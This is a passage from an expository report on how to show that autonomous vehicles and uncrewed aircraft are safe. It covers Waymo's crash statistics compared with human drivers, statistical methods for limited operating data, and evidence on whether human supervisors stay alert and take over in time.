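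The calculation also assumes a constant rate, independent collisions, unchanged software and representative conditions. These assumptions are unlikely to hold over 30 years. Aircraft wear out, so the rate may rise. A fault in software that every aircraft shares could cause several collisions in a week. Operators would update the software during that time, and hours flown before an update don't automatically count as evidence about the aircraft after it. If a flying school opens at the small airfield in year 20, most of the record will come from when the route was quieter.

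Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) partly defend the constant rate in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem that catches most of the errors of its machine-learning software. If that subsystem stays the same, the overall accident rate might be roughly constant even as the software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, since new software can make new kinds of error that the subsystem doesn't catch.

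### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

Cars offer a better test of the method than aircraft because there are many more of them. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. At the time, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes.

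American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common than deaths, so detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't show the cars are safe through test driving alone, at least before putting them on sale.

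Those fleet sizes are now out of date. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance on surface streets in the same areas, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a death or serious injury. Waymo's cars had three, or 95% fewer. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo, or 82% fewer. A rough calculation that treats the human rates as exact gives 95% intervals of 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes and 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes.

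Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type, and these differences are all statistically significant:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
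| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The table includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement. Among crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, Waymo had nine head-on crashes where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

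Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and it publishes the data so others can check it. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The results have changed little while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

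The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint released in July, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

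The smaller sample left some comparisons inconclusive. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but the 40% reduction in being hit from behind was not quite statistically significant. Teoh and colleagues had only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, and the interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to nearly four times as many. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

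Nobody can run the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by more than its crashes overall, they become a smaller share. This can show what a company's cars are relatively good or bad at, but not whether they are safer than people, because a fleet with twice the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers.

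### Whether the data settle deaths

Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it says it hasn't driven far enough to establish a difference in fatal crashes, which it doesn't report separately.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. This rate is higher than the figure of 1.09 mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out motorways. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to be involved in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo was involved in none, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also be involved in none about a third of the time.

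Human-driven cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. By the same calculation as for the cargo aircraft, Waymo's rate would be significantly lower if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, but not if they had been in two or three. Any fatal crashes are among its three serious ones, so the result depends on how many of those three the police reports record as fatal.

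Injury data can also support a claim about deaths. If serious crashes fell by 95%, fatal ones would probably have fallen too. This assumes that a serious crash involving a driverless car is about as likely to kill somebody as one involving a human driver. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look much safer than it was.

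### Which human figure?

All of these percentages depend on the human rate, which is much less certain than the driverless one.

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo's sensors record even minor scrapes. American estimates suggest that about 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported, as do 32% of those that injure somebody. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes, which people are less likely to hide, and the reduction there is also 82%.

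Teoh and colleagues adjusted the driverless crash count instead. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They judged that 78% of the crashes wouldn't have been reported. This is subjective, as they admit, so at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" as reportable, which worked against the driverless cars. Their judgements also fit the crash records fairly well. Police involvement was recorded in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of those they didn't.

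Insurance claims can be compared without relying on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in the same areas.

Location affects the comparison more than reporting does. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars have 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's cars therefore have 71% fewer injury crashes than humans in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco, even though their own injury crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco.

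The IIHS figure for human injury crashes in San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure. This is probably mainly because the IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive most and adds unreported crashes. The IIHS also applied a stricter test to the driverless crashes, so it would be wrong to combine one study's human rate with the other's Waymo rate. Both studies still find large reductions in injury crashes in the city, but a difference this large is a reason to be wary of a safety case that quotes "the human rate" without explaining where it came from.

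Even the choice of unit can make a comparison of crash rates misleading. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo points out that this is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet of average drivers look 75% worse than average.

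The human rate also changes with time. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. If crewed cargo aircraft improved that quickly, a 30-year trial would end up comparing the uncrewed aircraft with crewed models that were no longer in use.

### The average driver and the attentive one

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that including them measures the technology's effect on present roads. Teoh and colleagues accept that as a legitimate question, but note that it differs from asking how well a human *could* drive, and that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Britain's draft principles for automated vehicles set a stricter standard by comparing vehicles with unimpaired, law-abiding drivers.

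Before release, Waymo tests its driving software against a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. This driver is always sober, awake and looking at the danger when it appears. No real driver manages this all the time, so the model sets a higher standard than a typical sober driver. Engineers can put the model and the software into the same simulated situation and compare them. But a crash rate for NIEON drivers is hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

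The data allow a rough test of whether the choice matters. Kalra and Paddock cited figures in which alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These categories overlap, and the factor didn't necessarily cause the crash. If removing all such driving halved the human crash rate, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 64%, and in serious crashes from 95% to 90%. Its advantage therefore probably doesn't depend on including such drivers in the comparison, but an operator that crashed 30% less often than average drivers would crash more often than careful ones.

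Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The second result is more informative because software has to notice someone else's mistake and react in time to avoid the crash. It can avoid starting many fatal crashes without much skill, since it keeps to the speed limit and can't be drunk. The set of crashes still favours the software in one respect, because it includes only crashes that human drivers had and therefore none caused by mistakes that only software would make.

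### Getting by with fewer hours

The cargo team can't wait 30 years, so it has to use other evidence as well. Each kind of evidence shortens the trial by adding an assumption.

One way is to use what the team knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics starts with a "prior", which describes how likely the team thinks each possible collision rate is, and updates it as the aircraft flies. When there are no collisions, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement from the team, such as "we are 80% sure that the rate is below one collision per million hours". The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence.

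For a clean record, the least favourable prior is simple. It places the 80% exactly at one collision per million hours and the other 20% just above the crewed rate. If θ is the team's initial confidence, ε is the rate it believes it has achieved, p is the crewed rate and T is the number of hours flown, the confidence that the aircraft meets the target is approximately:

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

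With θ at 80%, the fleet reaches 95% confidence after about 173,000 hours, or 17 years instead of 30. With θ at 90%, it needs about 83,000 hours. But with θ at 50%, it needs 327,000 hours, which is longer than the simple calculation. (The two kinds of "95%" mean different things. Here it is the probability that the rate is low enough, given everything the team knows. In the simple calculation, it means that a fleet at the crewed rate would have had a clean record only 5% of the time.)

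Under this method, a single collision greatly increases the number of hours required. To account for one, the team must also state the lowest collision rate that present technology could achieve, which is above zero because even perfect software can't prevent every hardware failure. If that rate is one collision per ten million hours and θ is 80%, a single collision raises the requirement from 173,000 hours to about 620,000. The increase is this large because the least favourable prior now places the 80% at the lowest rate, where a collision is so unlikely that having one is strong evidence that the team was wrong.

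This method adds an assumption, the value of θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, were free of dangerous faults. That is reasonable for a conventional safety subsystem, but a new kind of neural network may have no similar systems to compare it with. A confident engineer could then shorten the trial by nine years just by raising θ from 80% to 90%.

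Records should also show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that it failed four times in 50,000 decisions, an assessor can't tell which kind of failure these were. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The cargo team should therefore record whether each error of its traffic detector was a needless swerve or a missed aircraft.

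Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with a small deployment and claims only that the next short period will probably be free of failures. Each safe period supports a slightly larger deployment. This limits the harm while the evidence is weak, but it assumes that the next period will resemble the last.

Scenario tests need less flying because engineers can simulate more converging aircraft in an afternoon than the fleet would meet in years. Simulation results support a claim about the collision rate only if the scenarios are representative and the simulator is accurate. An assessor also needs to know when enough testing has been done and how much risk remains. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work that criticises 2020s practice for often lacking a good statistical answer to these questions.

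Near misses are the third source of evidence. Suppose crewed aircraft have 100 near misses for every collision, and a crewed fleet would have ten near misses a year. If the uncrewed fleet has only three in its first year, its near-miss rate is significantly lower. But to conclude anything about collisions, the team has to assume that the same ratio holds for uncrewed aircraft, and it may not. An aircraft whose software can't detect gliders might have very few near misses with powered aircraft and still hit the first glider it meets. Its near misses with gliders would also go unrecorded unless somebody else noticed them.

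For similar reasons, Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on trends in how often human drivers take over from test vehicles. These trends are useful for planning, but a fall in takeovers doesn't establish that the remaining failures are harmless.

### Objections to the car data

The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends almost entirely on how many crashes would be expected over Waymo's mileage, which is much the smaller of the two. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that this mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, and that this limits the comparison. It does so less than one might think, because adding another trillion human miles would hardly change the precision. Deaths are harder to compare because a human fleet would have had only about six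 over Waymo's mileage.

Infobae also reports a more serious criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Swiss Re addressed this with a second benchmark of recent car models. Waymo's advantage barely shrank, to 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo adds that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes. Braking would therefore reduce crashes by about an eighth, well short of 82%.

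Driverless taxis also spend much of their time empty. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes they compared with crashes involving human drivers. Fewer people can be injured when a car is empty, which inflates the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. It's debatable whether this should count as a distortion, because sending a car without a driver does expose fewer people to danger, though the benefit is smaller if the empty journeys add traffic.

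Waymo replies that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause more crashes overall. This understates its case for journeys that replace human driving, because at a fifth of the crash rate, mileage would have to rise fivefold. But the reply doesn't cover journeys that replace train travel.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate dashboards can work as publicity, playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's breakdown by city and crash type partly answers this objection, but it doesn't cover traffic jams, because crash rates leave out a car that blocks a fire engine without touching it. They also leave out a cargo aircraft that forces the airfield to close without a collision.

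The results also describe a particular service, whose cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". And the figures combine many versions of the software. Waymo had accumulated 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so over a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026, but even those miles may be weak evidence for the safety of an update released next week.

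Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version is safe enough. It treats the crash data as a later check on that process.

### Large fleets and small ones

The exposure needed depends on how much safer the system really is. The table below gives the exposure needed for at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system has fewer accidents than human operators. It uses the IIHS rate for fatal crashes on surface streets.

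| True accident rate | Accidents human operators would have had | Driverless cars, fatal crashes | Cargo fleet, serious collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% lower | 6 | 290 million miles | 63 years |
| 50% lower | 19 | 880 million miles | 190 years |
| 20% lower | 141 | 6.4 billion miles | 1,410 years |

Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter. If they have 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, Waymo should be able to show this about now. If they have 50% fewer, it will take about three more years, and if they have 20% fewer, about 30 years at the present pace.

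People will have to trust the comparison with human drivers, as well as see enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, place and mode of operation, and want crash reports to use the same injury scale as police records. They spent a lot of time removing duplicates from 1,692 records to identify 977 separate incidents, and they consider reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. It would also help if someone other than the operator set the human benchmark before seeing the results, and if the operator reported separately on pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other cars. A large fleet could meet all these conditions within a few years.

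The cargo fleet couldn't show that it was as safe as a crewed fleet. After five years without a collision, the most it could claim with 95% confidence is that its collision rate is below one per 17,000 hours, and that limit is six times the crewed rate. It might discover much sooner that it was worse than a crewed fleet. Two collisions in the first two years would be strong evidence of that, since a fleet at the crewed rate would have less than a 2% chance of two or more collisions in that time.

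Ten operators flying the same aircraft could together reach 300,000 hours in three years if their software and routes were similar enough to be treated as the same. This condition is harder to meet for a military fleet, because the fleet may be small, be modified often and move from a quiet training area to a crowded theatre of operations.

Small fleets often lack a reliable figure for human performance as well. Suppose the crewed cargo aircraft flew 100,000 hours and had one serious collision. The best estimate of their rate is one per 100,000 hours, but the 95% interval runs from about one in four million hours to one in 18,000. If the uncrewed aircraft's rate fell within that range, even knowing it exactly would not show whether it matched the crewed rate.

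## How each approach treats the human supervisor

Even if the cargo fleet flew long enough to build up a useful collision record, the record wouldn't measure the safety of the aircraft alone, because the supervisor may have prevented some collisions. The safety case has to state whether the supervisor is part of the system or part of its operating environment.

Whether a safety case treats the human supervisor as part of the system or part of its environment affects what the team has to prove. If the supervisor is part of the system, a missed alert is a system failure, and the team has to estimate how often it happens, as it would for a radar fault. If the supervisor is part of the environment, the team may be tempted to assume that they will be there and do their job, as it assumes that the airfield has a runway.

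### Seven roles for people

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009), Alexander, Herbert and Kelly list seven roles that people can have around an autonomous system:

- Safety function: standing by and intervening when something goes wrong.
- Doing what the machine can't: performing tasks that nobody has managed to automate.
- General intelligence: interpreting procedures, and improvising when they run out.
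- Mediator: passing messages between the machine and other people, and explaining what it is doing.
- Maintainer: inspecting and repairing it.
- Peer: sharing a road or airspace with it.
- Rescuer: retrieving it when it breaks down.

The cargo supervisor has the first four roles. He can veto a landing place, he chooses a route around bad weather, he deals with situations that no procedure covers, and he talks to the airfield. A safety case that treats him only as a safety function would leave out his other three roles and the engineers who maintain the aircraft.

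The last two roles are even easier to forget. A British Army officer was killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone, a death that a count of mid-air collisions would miss. Peers, such as the pilot of the light aircraft, must be able to predict what the machine will do. An unusual avoiding turn might be the best in theory but still be dangerous if the other pilot doesn't expect it. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an autonomous system can be too clever and flexible to be safe.

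Sometimes a system has a human supervisor because the law or public opinion requires somebody to be in charge. That may be a good reason to employ one, but it isn't evidence that the supervisor prevents accidents.

### Drawing the boundary

The paper proposes a practical boundary, the Combined Autonomous System, which contains the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator. Engineers analyse how this combination responds to a set of expected scenarios. From outside, it looks the same as a crewed system. The pilot of the light aircraft needs the cargo aircraft to turn in time, whether software or a supervisor makes the decision. The top-level requirements can therefore be the same as for a crewed aircraft, and designers can decide how to divide the work between software and supervisor.

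Alexander and colleagues call this approach merely adequate and warn that a single responsible operator can become the one person to blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people already blame drivers for accidents those drivers couldn't reasonably have prevented. Another difficulty is that each supervisor in the cargo fleet looks after several aircraft. The same person is therefore part of several "combined" systems, and a problem with one aircraft can leave the others without an operator.

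A wider system boundary would include everyone whose work affects safety. In 2009 there were few methods for analysing a system that way. In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats a person who can take over from the machine as a control function within the system. They also want the safety case to address the risk that the operator's understanding of the machine differs from its design.

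Methods for understanding the wider work system now exist, but few projects seem to use them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects that a York research programme had supported, and found that only one, on ambulance calls, had applied such a method.

Whichever boundary the team chooses, Alexander and colleagues recommend starting the analysis without anything that is there purely for safety, including an operator. For the cargo aircraft, this would show which hazards the design handles by itself and which depend on the supervisor.

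### Spending the same saving twice

An aircraft with nobody on board poses no risk to a crew, so it has some margin under a fixed limit on risk to life. A team could use that margin to allow less reliable components or less operator control, and the aircraft would still be as safe overall as a crewed one. But Alexander and colleagues warn that the team can use the margin only once, and they suspect that many people try to use it repeatedly.

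This can happen by accident, as some invented figures show. Suppose the crewed cargo aircraft caused 20 deaths per million flight hours, 12 of them among its own crew, and that 20 is the limit. One department proposes cheaper parts, which would double how often incidents occur. Another proposes giving each supervisor more aircraft, which would double the proportion of incidents that are fatal.

| Design | Deaths among crew | Other deaths | Total |
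|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Uncrewed, otherwise unchanged | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Uncrewed, cheaper parts | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Uncrewed, fewer supervisors | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Uncrewed, both changes | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Each proposal passes if its department compares it with the unchanged uncrewed aircraft, but together the proposals exceed the limit by 60%. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a single record of how much risk the whole aircraft is still allowed and subtract the risk added by each change.

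It's also debatable whether the team may use the saving. Either change alone doubles the number of deaths among people in other aircraft and on the ground, so neither would be acceptable under the Civil Aviation Authority's policy of equivalence. ALARP also doesn't allow an operator to let risk rise to a limit just because the limit exists.

### What the three approaches assume about him

A human-equivalence argument can treat the supervisor fairly simply, by comparing the uncrewed aircraft and its supervisor, as a single system, with a crewed aircraft. Accident rates for that system reflect both the accidents the supervisor prevented and any he caused. But the result applies only to the staffing in place when the data were collected. If the supervisor corrects most of the aircraft's bad decisions, the system may be as safe as a crewed aircraft even though the aircraft alone is far less safe.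 This weakness would become apparent only when the link fails or the operator gives the supervisor more aircraft to watch.

An autonomy-level argument assigns duties to the supervisor but doesn't show that the supervisor can perform them. For example, Level 3 of the scale for road vehicles requires a person to be ready to take over on request, but citing that definition doesn't show that the person will do so in time.

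Frizell and Weir (2024) argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that some levels of autonomy create duties that people are badly suited to. Automation tends to fail at short notice and in complicated situations, so the person on standby has to take over when least able to, and may be out of practice because the automation normally does the work. They advise warship designers to avoid Levels 3 and 4 if possible. The handover from a Level 4 car can usually be planned for the end of a motorway, but nobody can plan when a warship will suffer battle damage.

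They also show that such a duty can arise unintentionally. If designers automate two jobs and have one remaining operator monitor both, they create a Level 3 relationship, even if each piece of automation was meant to work by itself.

Safety guides generally assume that somebody is in control. The Department of Defense's rule on aborting operations assumes an authorised person or controller, and a team can follow it by providing a button and naming who may press it. But if the team has to explain why the button reduces risk, it finds that the reason depends on somebody noticing the danger in time. An explicit-rationale argument is therefore the most likely of the three approaches to expose the assumption, though the guide doesn't supply evidence for it.

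### Whether supervisors stay alert

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research on this problem, which began with experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. He asked people to watch or listen for occasional brief signals. They missed more of them as time went on, with a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. An instruction that supervisors must remain vigilant at all times is therefore poor evidence that they will.

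Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from background noise, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or lose concentration. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a clearer display might help a supervisor who hesitates over doubtful signals, but not one who is thinking about something else.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring that found similar declines in vigilance in realistic conditions. It does so in reply to the psychologist Peter Hancock's criticism that the decline is an artefact of boring laboratory tasks. The 2009 York paper makes a related point about control rooms in nuclear and chemical plants, where operators have little to do for long periods and then suddenly have to intervene. It quotes the psychologist James Reason, who thought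 this work "wholly ill-matched to the strengths and weaknesses of human cognition". Pilots and air traffic controllers are less affected because their work keeps them involved, so their record is a poor guide to how well supervisors of autonomous aircraft will perform.

A recent experiment comes closer to the cargo supervisor's job. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve people monitor a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its decisions were correct. The decisions came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after longer waits and didn't respond to about a tenth of the decisions. The sample was small and the changes were deliberately hard to spot, so these figures don't transfer directly to a real control room. But the longest wait was 92 seconds,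 while an individual cargo supervisor might wait several years for his first engine failure, because the whole fleet has about one a year.

### How long it takes to intervene

Most of the evidence on intervention comes from cars. Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one large analysis it cites, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across studies, but individual study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, a few people typically take much longer than the rest, so a design based on the average will not give the slowest drivers enough time.

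Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers who either monitored the system or read a newspaper. The readers responded more slowly and less consistently to requests to take over. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in simulated driving at 70 mph. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest drivers had taken over recently. But the situations weren't urgent, and people generally respond faster in an emergency.

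Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need to respond to a request, but get worse when they have much more. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two vehicles prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

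A supervisor can also look at a danger and still fail to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers in this situation, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand, but the drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A camera that checks where the cargo supervisor is looking would therefore show only that he isn't distracted, unlike the backup driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, who was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment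 and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

Even a prompt intervention takes time to have an effect. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems on ordinary roads. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

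This means that a safety case must also cover the period after the human takes control. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because they were already approaching another car and braking takes a moment to work.

These results rule out relying on the cargo aircraft's supervisor in the head-on encounter, where he has two seconds to respond. They are less clear about the landing place, where he has twenty seconds. Most people in the car experiments would have responded within that time, but drivers sit in the vehicle and feel it move, while the supervisor first has to work out which aircraft has alerted him and why.

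### Supervising several aircraft

There is much less evidence on remote supervision. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring a simulated drone with monitoring a simulated ground vehicle. The 18 participants rated their situational awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which could face hazards from 14 positions, some above or below it, compared with eight for the ground vehicle. A vest that vibrated to indicate the hazard's position improved the awareness ratings without increasing workload.

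The cargo team could reasonably use this result to improve its control room, but not to show that its supervisor can intervene. Participants watched one vehicle at a time and only reported what they noticed. The hazards also appeared after about ten seconds, so nobody had time to lose concentration.

How many vehicles one person can supervise is an open question. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, cites earlier researchers who asked what the maximum is, how much switching between vehicles impairs performance, and how many extra operators are needed when one vehicle requires a takeover. The study measured how people performed when several vehicles sent requests in parallel.

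Average workload can be misleading. Suppose the cargo supervisor watches six aircraft, each of which needs his help for three minutes every ten hours. If the requests are independent, the chance that he is already busy with one of the other five when an aircraft calls is about 2.5%. But if a storm closes the route and all six call at once, he has 18 minutes of work and the last aircraft waits 15 minutes, whereas an aircraft whose engine fails at 300 metres can wait only one minute.

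### "The operator will prevent that"

Alexander and colleagues single out "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as the false solution that people are most tempted to apply to every hazard. The operator will sometimes prevent the hazard, but this is a claim about the operator as a component of the system, and it needs its own evidence.

Suppose the cargo team claims that the supervisor stops nine out of ten dangerous choices of landing place. Several things have to go right each time:

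- Claim: the supervisor stops 90% of dangerous choices.
  - Claim: the link works. If one engine failure in ten also stops the radio, it works 90% of the time.
  - Claim: he notices the request in time. Suppose he does so 95% of the time.
  - Claim: he recognises that the place is dangerous. Suppose he does so 90% of the time.

Multiplying these gives 77%, so more than twice as many dangerous choices get through as the team claimed. Because of the radio, even a perfect supervisor could only just reach 90%.

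Testing the supervisor's performance takes far less time than testing the collision rate, which needs 300,000 flight hours. If he catches the dangerous choice in each of 29 staged emergencies, the team can be 95% confident that he misses no more than one in ten. If he misses one, the team needs 46 emergencies for the same confidence. Each emergency has to come unexpectedly during an ordinary shift, with the usual number of aircraft to watch, because running all 29 in one afternoon would only measure how well an alert person performs. The team also has to test several supervisors. If frequent drills keep supervisors alert, the operator has to continue them for as long as the safety case relies on the result.

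### The driver inside ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Controllability has four classes, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Together, the ratings determine how rigorous the engineering must be, so a manufacturer can meet a lower requirement if it shows that drivers will usually avoid the harm.

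Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard defines controllability in terms of "the timely reactions of the driver". The controllability classes assume an attentive driver, so they can't apply directly at Levels 4 and 5, where nobody is driving. A manufacturer that carried over a good rating from the conventional version of a car would be taking credit for a driver that the autonomous version doesn't have.

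The assumption is questionable even when there is a driver. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study of 32 people using Level 2 automation. When the system reached its limit on a bend, all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. When the car braked for no reason, 25 couldn't override it with the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a vehicle manual. The study was small and run in a simulator, but it tested whether drivers can control the vehicle when the automation fails, which is what a controllability rating estimates.

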